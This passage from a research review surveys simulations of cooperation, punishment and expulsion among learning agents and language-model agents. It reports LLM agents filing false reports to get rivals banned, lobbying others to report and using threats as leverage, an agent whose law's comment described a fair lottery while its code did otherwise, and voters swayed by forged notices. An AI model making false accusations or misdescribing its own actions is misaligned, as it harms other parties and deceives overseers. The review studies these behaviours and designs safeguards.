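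Retaliation mattered because exclusion was incomplete. Each agent played two games a round on average, one with the partner it chose and one with an agent that chose it. A defector that nobody chose missed the second kind of game, but it could still choose a partner, which then had to play. Avoiding defectors had no disadvantage for the other agents, but retaliating did. A tit-for-tat agent that punished a defector had a defection on its own record, which made others less likely to choose it in the next round. During the third phase, the agents that always cooperated earned the most. They were second-order free riders, benefiting from retaliation they left to others, but enough agents retaliated to keep cooperation going.

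The result also depended on how often agents explored by acting at random. Agents that explored too much cooperated less in the end, while those that explored too little never reached cooperation, even after twice as many episodes.

A good reputation is much less useful if agents cannot choose their partners. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) matched ten agents at random and gave each a public reputation. An agent earned a good one by cooperating with reputable partners and defecting against disreputable ones. When cooperation produced five times what the cooperator gave up, models in which agents copy successful neighbours predicted about 70% cooperation under this rule, but Q-learning agents cooperated hardly more than they did under a useless rule. When cooperation produced ten times what the cooperator gave up,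 they reached only about 40%. Copying models, including Sasaki and Uchida's, may therefore overestimate cooperation among agents that learn only from their own rewards. Fixing the behaviour of some agents in advance helped the rest to cooperate.

### Learning to cut off a defector

The agents in the 2019 study could avoid choosing a defector but could not refuse to play with one. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents refuse. They used only two agents, each with separate policies, or learned rules for choosing actions, for whether to cooperate or defect and whether to connect or disconnect.

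Two agents played only when both chose to connect. Two cooperators earned 1 each, and two defectors earned 0. If only one defected, it earned 2 and its partner lost 1. Disconnected agents earned 0. Each run lasted 200,000 episodes of ten steps, and the researchers ran every version 15 times with different random seeds.

In some versions they fixed part of one agent's behaviour and let it learn the rest.

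| What the researchers fixed in one agent | Agents always connected | Agents could disconnect at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No lasting cooperation | No lasting cooperation |
| It always cooperates | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation falls about halfway through training, then recovers |
| It plays tit-for-tat | Most runs reach cooperation | Cooperation comes sooner and lasts |
| It connects to cooperators and disconnects from defectors | No cooperation | No cooperation |

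Agents that always cooperated learned to exclude defectors, which was their only protection against exploitation. By the end of training, they chose to connect 63.4% of the time after their partner had cooperated and 39.9% of the time after it had defected. Tit-for-tat agents could protect themselves by defecting, so they rarely learned to disconnect.

Always-cooperating agents needed frequent chances to disconnect. When they could disconnect only every other step, they connected to cooperators 32.7% of the time and to defectors 28.5%, so they mostly avoided connecting to either type.

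Even the larger gap only weakly deters defection. At these average rates, a partner that always wants to connect earns about 0.63 a step by always cooperating and about 0.80 by always defecting. The agent would have to connect to cooperators at least twice as often as to defectors to remove the advantage of defecting. The averages may combine runs in which agents discriminated sharply with runs in which they hardly did, which could explain why cooperation still recovered.

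The last row of the table matters most to a community that wants to make exclusion a rule. In that row, one agent reliably cut off defectors but was free to defect itself, and the pair never learned to cooperate. Ueshima and colleagues explain that both agents started defecting so quickly that neither experienced the difference between being accepted and being shut out.

The payoffs show why exclusion had so little force. Suppose the agent that enforces the rule cooperates half the time, as an untrained agent might. A partner that cooperates is then equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1, for an average of 0. It would also earn 0 if it were disconnected, so it has no reason to cooperate to stay connected. Once the enforcer has learned to defect, no connection with it is worth more than 0. In the deterrence condition, this means d is zero. Exclusion can deter only if members of the group already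 cooperate to some extent, so that an excluded agent loses the benefit of that cooperation.

The option to disconnect was not enough to produce cooperation either. In another version, the researchers stopped the agents from learning whom to connect to. The agents then chose connections at random, so both agents in a pair were willing to connect only a quarter of the time, and almost no cooperation developed.

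With only two agents, neither could replace a bad partner, and an excluded agent had no one else to interact with. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin find that selfish learning usually fails to produce the best outcome in a fixed pair but can succeed in a large population whose members have some choice of partner.

### Punishment short of exclusion

Agents can also punish a defector without refusing to deal with it. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) tested such punishment in groups of five agents, with and without partner choice. A punisher lost 10 points and its target lost 3. If the target had defected, the punisher also received a reward.

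When the reward was 7, agents lost 3 overall by punishing a defector, and no group learned to cooperate. This was true even with partner choice, although agents could see one another's reputations and improved their own by punishing defectors. When the reward was 12, agents gained 2 overall by punishing a defector, and they learned to cooperate in every version of the simulation, including those without partner choice. The prospect of attracting better partners was therefore too weak to overcome second-order free riding, but a direct net gain from punishing was enough.

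Agents that could punish only their own partners often punished cooperators for about the first 140 of 2,000 episodes, then learned to punish only defectors. When bystanders did the punishing, groups reached a higher level of cooperation, but some bystanders never stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defection may have become rare before every bystander had learned whom to punish.

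If agents need practice to enforce rules well, pointless rules might help by giving them more. According to Dasgupta and Musolesi, Köster and colleagues (2022) studied 12 agents that collected berries and could punish one another. The agents punished innocent members less often when their rules included "silly" ones that benefited nobody. Extra rules make the pattern of offence and punishment easier to learn, which can help agents enforce the rules that matter. But the agents' own interests did not conflict with the group's, so the simulation does not show that silly rules help agents overcome a temptation to cheat.

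Köster and colleagues wrote the rules themselves, but Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the agents develop their own in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. In one of their games, agents planted and ate berries of three colours, and each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered. Everyone gained if the group settled on a single colour, but half the agents preferred red and half green. Planting also took time away from eating, so agents had an incentive to leave it to others.

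Agents could zap one another. The first zap froze the target for 25 steps and marked it. A second zap while the mark lasted removed the target from the game for 25 steps, with a penalty of 10. The removal was a brief form of exclusion, though the study does not separate its effect from the effect of freezing.

Each agent learned from everyone's zaps to predict what the group would punish. It received a small extra reward for zapping in line with that prediction and a penalty for zapping against it. Groups of these agents settled on one colour more often than ordinary agents did, and they earned more. They did not zap less, so the improvement must have come from zapping different targets. In a second game, the benefit was smaller when agents learned only from the zaps they saw themselves.

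The extra reward resembles the "little morality" that Hirshleifer and Rasmusen needed to make members punish. Like their threat of ostracism, it could also support a bad custom. Some groups settled on planting blue berries, which no agent preferred, and punished anyone who planted another colour.

The agents in this study also had difficulty retaining a norm that worked, and their early gains faded if they kept updating their predictions throughout training. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the agents may have forgotten how to judge an offence once it had disappeared. The researchers solved the problem by freezing the predictions after a set time.

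### How much agents need to know about one another

The 2019 agents could observe the last move of every potential partner. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) found that agents could also learn Out-for-Tat, a rule of leaving partners that defect and staying with those that cooperate. These agents also had information about a new partner's past behavior. Three studies from 2026 change how much information agents have.

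Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, simulated 30 agents that at first knew only what each of the others had last done to them. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20%. It rose above 40% when both players, not just the one that had chosen its partner, learned from each game whether the other was worth choosing again. The researchers then added, for each game, a randomly selected agent that watched it. Every agent started one game a round, so each also watched about one. Over 90% of games then ended in mutual cooperation.

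A community may therefore need to observe only a little of what its members do. The observers in this simulation remembered what they saw and told nobody, so they didn't have to rely on victims' reports. This avoids the problem Ali and Miller identified, in which a victim gains by keeping quiet, and it also prevents false reports.

In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) removed all information about strangers. Their 20 agents met at random, and after each game either partner could leave. Two cooperators got 3 each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while its partner got nothing.

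If agents cooperated with every stranger, a cheat could take 5 from one partner, move on, and take 5 from the next. The agents learned to defect in their first game with a new partner and to stay with that partner anyway. From the second game on, most cooperated with cooperators and left defectors. The loss from defection in the first game resembles the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, except that both partners bear it.

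With these payoffs, one round of dues is barely enough. An agent that defected in the first game with each new partner, cheated that partner's cooperation in the second and then left would earn 1 and 5 alternately, averaging 3. A faithful partner earns 1 once and 3 in every later game. But if most cooperators are already in lasting partnerships, a cheater that leaves may meet mainly other cheaters.

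More information can also help defectors. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) extended the 2019 study to 32 agents and varied the length of the record each agent could see. Longer records delayed cooperation because defectors could use a record of five or ten games to find partners that would not retaliate. Agents that always cooperate have almost no defections in their history, while agents that retaliate have some.

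When agents saw who their partner was and a record of only one game, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. Son and colleagues explain that a defector could learn to exploit one particular agent and keep choosing it, while a cooperator, which many agents chose, had to learn separately how to respond to each of them. With records of five or ten games, agents relied less on identity, and mutual cooperation rose above 50%.

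The number of possible partners also affects cooperation. When Son and colleagues matched agents at random with their neighbours in a network, densely connected networks mostly ended in mutual defection. An agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same kind of partner twice in a row, so it learns less from retaliation. *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (2025) also notes that successes with pairs do not carry over easily to networks, where a cooperator surrounded by defectors does badly. Its title indicates that agents can overcome this if they learn whom to connect to as well as how to play.

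### Why the agents have to differ

Leaving a bad partner helps only if the next one is likely to be better. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) prove this for policy-gradient agents, which directly adjust the probability of each action instead of estimating its value. In their game, a player gets b if its partner cooperates and nothing if its partner defects. A player that defects gets an extra c in either case.

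Suppose each agent plays two games and keeps its partner for the second only if both cooperated in the first. Ignoring random variation in learning, cooperation increases only if

b × V > 2c

where V is the variance across the population in how likely agents are to cooperate. The right side is what an agent gives up by cooperating in both games. The left side is what it gains from keeping a partner that has cooperated, since such a partner is likely to be more cooperative than average.

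In their simulations, b is 3 and c is 0.1, so V has to be more than about 0.067 for cooperation to increase. If every agent cooperates half the time, V is zero, so a new partner is as good as the old one and cooperation declines. If half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10%, V is 0.16 and cooperation increases, although the average agent still cooperates half the time. Longer partnerships make the condition easier to meet.

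The opposite rule, under which two defectors must stay together and all other pairs separate, works equally well over two games. It keeps defectors with one another and leaves cooperators free to find other partners. This kind of exclusion works by sorting agents, without anyone intending to punish. Cooperation dies out if partners always stay together or always separate.

The proof does not guarantee that everyone will cooperate. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the population split into a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors. Agents that started alike could become different by chance, and a high learning rate made this more likely because each lucky or unlucky game changed their behaviour more.

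This helps explain why Ueshima and colleagues got cooperation only after they made one agent always cooperate, which gave its partner something to lose. However, the proof covers populations, and they studied pairs.

### From small agents to language models

The agents in these simulations learned through thousands of episodes, and in *Defection at First Sight* cooperation became stable only after about a million episodes. A company would probably change or withdraw a commercial agent long before other agents had excluded it that often. A language model also starts with knowledge from human writing about cheats, grudges and forgiveness. It might shun a defector at their first meeting, so a group of language-model agents need not go through the four phases of the 2019 study.

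These simulations may be more informative about training. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. If a model learned only from its own rewards, among partners that did not yet retaliate, it might learn to seek out cooperators and exploit them.

The small agents could only cooperate, defect, choose a partner, disconnect or zap. They could not plead as Uurguu did, accuse a rival, secretly agree to keep trading with an outcast or come back under a new name. Their records were accurate, apart from the deliberate restrictions on what agents could see. These simulations therefore leave out many of the ways in which language-model agents could abuse or escape exclusion.

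Each simulated agent also learned separately, so they could become different. Many language-model agents, however, may be copies of one model with similar instructions. If they are all equally likely to cooperate, V is close to zero, and an agent gains nothing by leaving one copy for another. Different instructions or memories could create some variety.

Finally, the agents in the partner-choice studies were equals. No agent produced anything indispensable to the others or had a better group to join. Ueshima and colleagues suggest studying agents with unequal costs and benefits, which would be a first step towards simulating the exclusion of a powerful member.

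## Simulated societies of language-model agents that can vote to expel

Language-model agents can argue about a rule, write it down and vote on it, which the small agents in those simulations could not do. Some recent experiments also let them vote to remove one another, though not always for something the removed agent did.

### A fishery that can collapse

GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether language-model agents can share a resource without destroying it. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 units of fish. Each round, they decide how much to catch and then talk. The remaining fish double before the next round, up to the lake's limit.

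The agents can therefore catch 50 units a round forever. If they catch 60, the remaining 40 grow back only to 80. Another catch of 60 leaves 20, which grow to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third round. As with the shared pasture, each agent gains by taking a little more than its share.

In the original experiments, only the most powerful of fifteen models could sustain the resource, and the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (2025) largely reproduced these results. Agents in the original game could fish and talk but could not remove one another.

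### Agents that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Gregory Rehm of Meta let agents in a fishing game vote to expel one another. After fishing and talking, each agent can propose a law, written as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents or end an agent's membership. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and lists what would change. The agents see that list and a one-sentence summary before they vote. If a majority approves the law, it runs automatically every round.

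Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round. If its catch and savings fall short, it starves and leaves the game. Rehm varied how many fish the lake could hold and used eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Within a run, the same model played all five agents. Each model played five runs per condition, so each percentage in the table is based on 40 runs.

| Condition | Catch the lake can sustain in the end | What five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
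|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| No slack | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

A run succeeded if the lake lasted twelve rounds and no agent starved. Agents the others had removed did not count as starved. The improvement under plenty could be due to chance, since it is no longer significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons.

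Under fatal scarcity, the lake can feed four agents but not five, so removing one early could save the rest. The agents often recognized this. They made 2,171 valid proposals across the three conditions.

| What the law would do | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Help poorer agents | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Remove someone now, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
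| Remove someone only if a crisis comes later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

About 11% of the agents' proposals named another agent to remove even when resources were plentiful and removing an agent could not save anyone.

### Removal without an offence

These laws could remove an agent that had broken no rule. Of the 701 removal laws that agents drafted in the whole experiment, 689 used a formula to determine whom to remove instead of naming agents in the program. One law kept the first few agents on the membership list and removed the rest. Others removed the newest members, or those that could no longer feed themselves.

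There were also few obvious culprits. Under fatal scarcity, groups with laws caught too much in more than half of all rounds, but at most 1.08% of individual catches exceeded the whole group's sustainable share. This measure detects only extreme greed, since an agent could take three times its fair share without being counted.

The votes were therefore more like choosing who must leave an overloaded lifeboat than enforcing a norm. They are still relevant to enforcement, because expelling offenders by vote also requires members who are willing to remove someone.

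Self-interest explains part of the agents' reluctance. Under fatal scarcity, 118 bills named victims, and 91 of these would have removed at least two agents. Agents voted for a bill 6% of the time when it would remove them and 18% of the time when it would spare them. Agents that wrote bills often learned from the software test which agents their formula selected. In the runs without extended reasoning, they voted for their own bills 66% of the time when the test listed only other agents, and 19% when it listed the bill's writer.

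Only one of the 91 larger bills passed. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent proposed to remove four of the five members, including itself, and three of the four voted in favour. The remaining agent survived to the end. A comment in the bill's program described a fair lottery, but the program removed the longest-serving members. Voters saw a summary instead of the program, so they could have approved a rule that did something different from what its author described.

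### Removal now or later

To find out why some removal laws did better than others, Rehm put a law from one of the runs to new votes. When fish ran low, this law limited catches and suspended any agent that could not feed itself. By changing one number, Rehm made it remove an agent either immediately or only in a future crisis. Voters approved the law 8.3% of the time when the ballot named an immediate victim and 54.7% of the time when the removal would come later.

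These two versions differ in timing and in whether the ballot names anyone, so a follow-up experiment tested each difference separately. The table shows how often agents voted for each version.

| Who would be removed | Now, unnamed | Now, named | Later, unnamed | Later, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The voter | 14.0% | 3.8% | 53.8% | 15.3% |
| Another agent | 16.0% | 14.8% | 56.1% | 50.6% |

Timing mattered regardless of who the victim was, but naming mattered mainly when voters saw their own name. Not all models followed this pattern. Two models approved the deferred law at least 90% of the time, while GPT-5.4 Nano almost never did.

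The voters knew that the deferred law could remove someone. About two thirds mentioned this when they explained their votes, and showing them the full program did not close the gap. They may have thought removal was unlikely, which would be reasonable, since only 24 of the 66 deferred removal laws enacted in the main experiment were followed by a removal.

Like Rehm's law, a law to expel anyone who overfishes in the future would name no one at the time of the vote and take effect only later. If agents treat the two laws alike, they may adopt it much more readily than they would expel a particular offender. The software would then expel an offender without another vote, so a plea like Uurguu's would come too late. But Rehm's law responded to a shortage of fish, and agents might vote differently on a rule about misconduct.

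### Due process and the wording of the question

In another experiment, Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would remove one named member, and put different notes at the top of their instructions. One note, on due process, said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. The proposed removal met none of these requirements.

| Note | Approved removing another agent | Approved own removal | Approved own removal under fatal scarcity |
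|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% | 33.8% |
| The removed agent will find other work | 51.2% | 21.2% | 42.5% |
| The removed agent will not survive long | 39.6% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires due process | 22.5% | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Members owe a duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% | 91.2% |
| Your own survival comes first | 62.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The due-process note reduced support for removing another agent by about 28 percentage points, nearly three times as much as the warning that the agent would not survive long. It lowered support in all eight models. A community might therefore protect innocent members by stating what an accuser must prove, although more than a fifth of votes still approved a removal that broke the stated procedure. Rehm did not test whether the note would also make agents more willing to remove a member whose guilt had been proved.

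Agents' willingness to be removed ranged from 2.5% to 91.2% under fatal scarcity, depending on the note. The note about duty also praised hard decisions and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded. Even the baseline depends on the set-up. Half the votes in this experiment approved removing another named agent, compared with about 14% in the replay of the earlier law. The two experiments used different laws and descriptions of the lake, and this one included votes cast with extended reasoning. None of these percentages is a good estimate of how often deployed agents would expel a member.

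Agents can also be deceived into voting for a pointless removal. In a small test on Qwen 3.5 Flash, a forged official notice falsely stated that fish were scarce and that the victim had consented and would receive support. Approval rose from 3 of 40 votes to 37 of 40.

Changing the agents' reasoning, resources or powers also had large effects. When Rehm turned on extended reasoning under fatal scarcity, the success rate rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and agents removed members in all eleven successful runs. *Corrupted by Reasoning* found that reasoning models tended to become free riders in public goods games, so more reasoning does not reliably make groups govern themselves better. A shared reserve of 100 units also raised the success rate to 27.5%, but the agents kept all five members in ten of the eleven successful runs. When one agent could enact laws alone, every removal bill passed, but only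 15% of runs succeeded.

### Taking back the catch

*Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, studies a fishery with one greedy outsider, whereas Rehm's agents faced a shortage of fish with no single culprit. The outsider emptied the lake within two to three rounds, and social pressure from the other agents failed to stop it. When a majority could vote to return its catch to the lake immediately, results improved 2.7 to 4.3 times across four families of models. Ejecting the outsider or returning its catch after a delay worked less well.

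A likely reason is that the members eject the outsider only after it has done the damage. Suppose the lake holds 100 units, five members catch 7 each and the outsider catches 50. That leaves only 15 units, which grow to 30 by the next round.

| What the group does after the catch | Fish at the start of the next round |
|---|---|
| Returns the 50 immediately | 100 |
| Returns the 50 after the remaining fish have doubled | 80 |
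| Ejects the outsider, which keeps its catch | 30 |

If the five members must each catch 7 units, they need 35 in the next round, more than the lake then holds. Ejection stops the offender too late to save them. If they could live on less for a few rounds, the lake would recover, so the advantage of restitution should be smaller for resources that recover quickly or offences that do little damage at first.

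In the deterrence condition, restitution reduces the gain from defecting, whereas exclusion increases the later loss. Restitution can therefore work on a powerful member that would lose nothing by leaving. But like a fine, it works only if the group can take something from the offender, and a community of agents may be unable to recover stolen data or money that has already left its platform.

The experiment used only eight random seeds, though the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The vote was more necessary for some models than for others. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly restrained the outsider by talking to it, which would not work on an offender that ignores conversation.

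### A town that could vote its residents out

The fisheries last about a dozen rounds. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* (2026) is a much longer and looser simulation, in which ten agents live in a virtual town for about two weeks. They have jobs, memories and more than 120 tools, and they must earn energy to survive. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson and deception, but some of the tools make these acts possible. Agents can vote to change their constitution or remove a member, and any proposal needs 70% approval.

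Emergence AI, a company based in New York, ran five such towns, four with a single model and one with a mixture.

| Model | Recorded crimes | What happened to the residents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683, and still rising at the end | The run reached 15 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about four days | The town collapsed |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All died within seven days, having failed to do what they needed to survive |
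| Mixture of all four | 352 | Seven died, after which crime levelled off |

Emergence AI describes only one removal by vote and gives no total. An agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after the town's government and Mira's relationships had broken down. Proposals needed 70% to pass, so most of the other voters must have supported the removal too. According to Shaastra's *how ai agents societies evolve* (2026), Mira was facing the consequences of its actions, so misconduct may have played a part. Emergence AI does not report that the removal changed how the other agents behaved.

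Being able to expel residents did not keep order in the Gemini town, but the totals do not show whether the agents ever tried to do it. They may have disliked removing one another, as Rehm's agents did, or failed to reach the threshold. When ten residents vote, expulsion takes seven votes, so an offender and three allies can block it.

The Claude town had the opposite weakness, with its agents voting in favour 98% of the time across 58 proposals. A group that approves almost everything would do little to protect a member wrongly proposed for removal. Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but not in their own, so an agent's record among copies of itself may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

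The figures come from one run of each town, which Emergence AI chose as representative of several runs. The company presents the results as illustrations and makes no causal claims about the models.

### Whether agents write punishments into their rules

In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), six agents proposed and voted on their own rules in three games. In 30 runs, the agents never proposed a rule that members should pay to punish one another. They preferred minimum contributions, appeals to fairness and, in some cases, a 5% penalty for giving too little.

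The finding has a narrow scope because agents could pay to punish in only one of the three games, a public goods game that accounted for ten of the runs. The agents also voted without debate, and all of them used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. The agents could not expel anyone, because an overseer controlled by the researchers removed one agent every ten rounds.

In the public goods game, the overseer removed the agent with the least wealth. Exclusion on the wrong criterion can do more harm than no exclusion, and this rule worked against cooperation. If five agents each gave all 10 of their tokens and the sixth gave nothing, the free rider ended the round with 22.5 tokens and each contributor with 12.5, so the next agent removed would be a contributor.

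Niranjani and colleagues also used a search program to develop rules outside the game, keeping those that scored best. Under the resulting rules, every agent contributes 10 tokens and spends one to punish an agent that gives less. These rules scored 0.472, compared with 0.376 for the agents' own rules, on a scale with a practical maximum of about 0.6. When the researchers changed the game so that contributions destroyed value, the same rules still forced agents to contribute and scored 0.477, compared with 0.536 for the agents' own rules. The threat of punishment had sustained a harmful practice, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's theory predicts it can.

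Rehm's agents, by contrast, proposed removals all the time, possibly because their instructions for writing laws listed membership among the things a law could change. Agents may be more likely to write a sanction into their rules if their instructions show them that they can.

### Poor ratings and voting blocs

A community can also exclude members gradually, through many individual judgements. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), twelve agents played public goods games in groups of four and rated one another after every round. Agents with better ratings were more likely to be chosen for the next groups, and any agent whose average rating fell far enough was permanently excluded.

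Agents that gave too little received poor ratings, but fewer than 1% of agents were ever excluded. Those ratings hardly changed what low contributors gave in the next round, while discussion had an effect nearly six times as large. The deterrence condition suggests that the ratings had little effect because p, the probability of exclusion, was very low. Asking agents each round what others usually gave and what they ought to give raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B, were small and old by 2026 standards, and each combination of model and rules was run ten times.

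Agents' votes to remove others can also depend on group loyalties. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents must keep removing members until only a few are left. Each round, every agent names someone to remove, and about two thirds of the group must agree on the same member. No agent has done anything wrong, and none gains or loses by being removed, so the votes show only whom the agents side with.

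When agents could see each other's model family, they split into blocs by family. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match, the match between blocs and labels was between 0.55 and 0.76 with true labels and at most 0.08 without labels. False labels and arbitrary colours had almost the same effect as true labels. Groups of twelve were also 39% less likely to finish the task when they could see the true labels.

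Blocs of this kind could shield an offender. Removing one of twelve agents takes eight votes, so if five agents share a label and protect one another, the other seven cannot remove any of them. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents while the system's operator keeps a record of them. Agents could still exclude an individual by name, but they could no longer exclude a faulty model as a whole.

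The experiments used 50 runs per setting, more than most in this field, but tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download. The game could not test whether members that had actually cheated would lose the support of their own bloc.

### Elected managers

A group can elect someone to deal with offenders instead of voting on each one. In the elections that Faulkner and colleagues added to GovSim, leaders could only guide the discussion, and each agent still decided its own catch. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gave managers more power. Five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds, and the manager could see what each had given, fine those that gave too little and reward others, but it could not exclude anyone.

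Groups of Grok 3 agents contributed something 16% of the time without a manager and 100% of the time with one. For Qwen Plus, the figure rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on how the manager was chosen. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increases to enforcement, but only the groups with managers could exchange messages. In a separate experiment without managers, messages alone brought Grok to 95% and Qwen to 62%, so the manager may have added little for these two models.

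Mixed groups provide a fairer test, because their agents could exchange messages with or without a manager. With an elected manager, agents contributed something 99% to 100% of the time. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every group that included Qwen. Fines therefore seem to help restrain defectors, at least when cooperation means contributing any amount. Each setting had only five trials, and newer models have since replaced all those tested.

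A manager is a powerful member, since it controls the punishments and can offer rewards to its supporters. The agents almost never replaced their manager. Groups whose agents all used the same model kept theirs in all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed theirs in 4 of 48. Many of these groups were cooperating almost fully, so they may have had no reason to change. The voting rule also favoured the manager, because the candidate with the most votes won and challengers split the opposition vote.

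Managers and candidates also traded favours for votes in private. When the manager's job came with a salary of 5 tokens a round, three models that had never offered such deals began to do so. Ali and Liu found that secret payments of this kind could undermine collective punishment, although the agents here kept only 18% of the traceable bargains. A separate yes-or-no vote on removing the manager would at least prevent the opposition from splitting.

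## Experiments on false reports against competing agents

In most of the simulated societies, agents needed a majority to remove a member. Online platforms usually let a single user report an offender, and the platform then decides what to do. Ye and Steinhardt tested this arrangement with competing language-model agents, some of which used it to get rid of rivals.

### The three competitions

| Environment | What an agent does each round | How it scores |
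|---|---|---|
| Social media marketing | Posts an advertisement for its product | One point for each of 64 simulated users who picks its post as the best |
| Competing chatbots | Answers the same request as a randomly chosen opponent | A win if more of five simulated users prefer its answer |
| Fishery | Catches up to 100 fish from a shared lake, much as in GovSim | One point per fish |

Each simulation lasts up to 15 rounds, and half the agents are badly behaved. All agents receive a list of norms, which Ye and Steinhardt adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. Any agent can report another and give a reason, and the instructions mention that a report may get its target banned. Agents see a list of banned members but never learn who reported whom, so they cannot retaliate against a particular accuser.

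The researchers made the bad agents in four ways. In the main version, they fine-tuned (further trained) a Qwen model on the bad advice and insecure code mentioned earlier, none of which concerned reporting rivals. In the other three, they used prompts instead. They told one agent to win at all costs, gave another the same instruction with a hint that it could gain by getting competitors removed, and explicitly told the last to file reports for that purpose.

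### When every report removes its target

The simplest mechanism bans any agent that another agent reports. Under this rule, the fine-tuned agents filed mostly false reports in the social media and chatbot environments, and good agents were banned almost as fast as bad ones. Such a rule can hardly deter bad behavior, since behaving well does little to protect an agent from a ban.

Some agents wrote down their motives. One planned to report the sellers of similar products, and another reasoned that "it's always good to eliminate competition". In a language model's review of 896 transcripts from the social media environment, bad agents linked their reports to competition much more often than good agents did. Bad agents also sent private messages asking others to report a third agent, and in the fishery some used the threat of reporting competitors as leverage.

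In the fishery, by contrast, the fine-tuned agents mostly reported real violations, and the mechanism removed bad agents faster than good ones. This is probably partly because agents can see what everyone else caught, which makes overfishing easy to spot, and partly because removing a rival brings less immediate benefit. An agent catches whatever it asks for as long as enough fish remain, whereas on social media the agents divide at most 64 votes, and a rival's votes become available as soon as it is removed.

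But agents that had been told to win at all costs made false reports in the fishery too. They reported one another so freely that most agents were gone within three rounds. The prompt also told these agents to ignore ethical considerations, so their behaviour is less surprising than that of the fine-tuned agents.

The chatbot result also needs some caution. In early trials the chatbots rarely thought about reporting anyone, so Ye and Steinhardt added a sentence asking every agent to consider how to improve its standing and whether its last opponent deserved a report. Mentioning standing and reports together may have given the bad agents the idea of filing false reports to improve their standing. However, good agents read the same sentence and rarely filed false reports.

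The main pattern also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the social media environment, doubling the bad training examples from 10,000 to 20,000 increased the number of false reports.

The number of competitors made no clear difference, although an agent gains much less by removing one when there are more of them. If 16 agents share 64 votes equally, removing one frees 4 votes, or about 0.27 for each survivor. With 64 agents, each survivor gains only about 0.016. Since agents gave up nothing by reporting, any gain may have been enough. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the models may also not be sophisticated enough to adjust their strategy to how intense the competition is.

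### Checking the report and penalising the reporter

In the second mechanism, Checked, a small language model reviews each report before the platform acts on it. The checker reads the norms, the accuser's reason and the target's actions over the last three rounds, and the platform bans the target only if the checker finds a clear violation. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, because they considered large ones too expensive to run on every report. A false accuser still loses nothing and can try again in the next round.

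Backfire, the third mechanism, bans the accuser if the checker rejects its report. This discourages agents from flooding the platform with accusations. But it also bans an honest agent that makes one mistake or whose accurate report the checker wrongly rejects.

The fourth, RepVote, keeps a record of how reliable each reporter has been. If the checker has upheld v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them, the agent's reputation is

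(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent therefore starts at 2/3. When several agents report the same target, the platform adds up their reputations and runs a check once the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough, but an agent with a worse record needs further reports against the same target. The checker still decides whether to ban the target, so reputation affects only which accusations the platform checks.

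RepVote has a loophole. An agent can keep some influence indefinitely by mixing accurate reports with false ones. EscRepVote, the fifth mechanism, therefore makes each false report count for more than the one before. The first counts k times as much as an accurate report, the second 2k times, the third 3k times, and so on:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Suppose an agent has one valid report and two false ones, and k is 3, as in the main experiments. The symmetric rule gives it 3/6, or 0.50, and the escalating rule gives it 3/(4 + 9), or about 0.23. Two reports from agents with this record are enough to trigger a check under the symmetric rule, but the escalating rule requires three.

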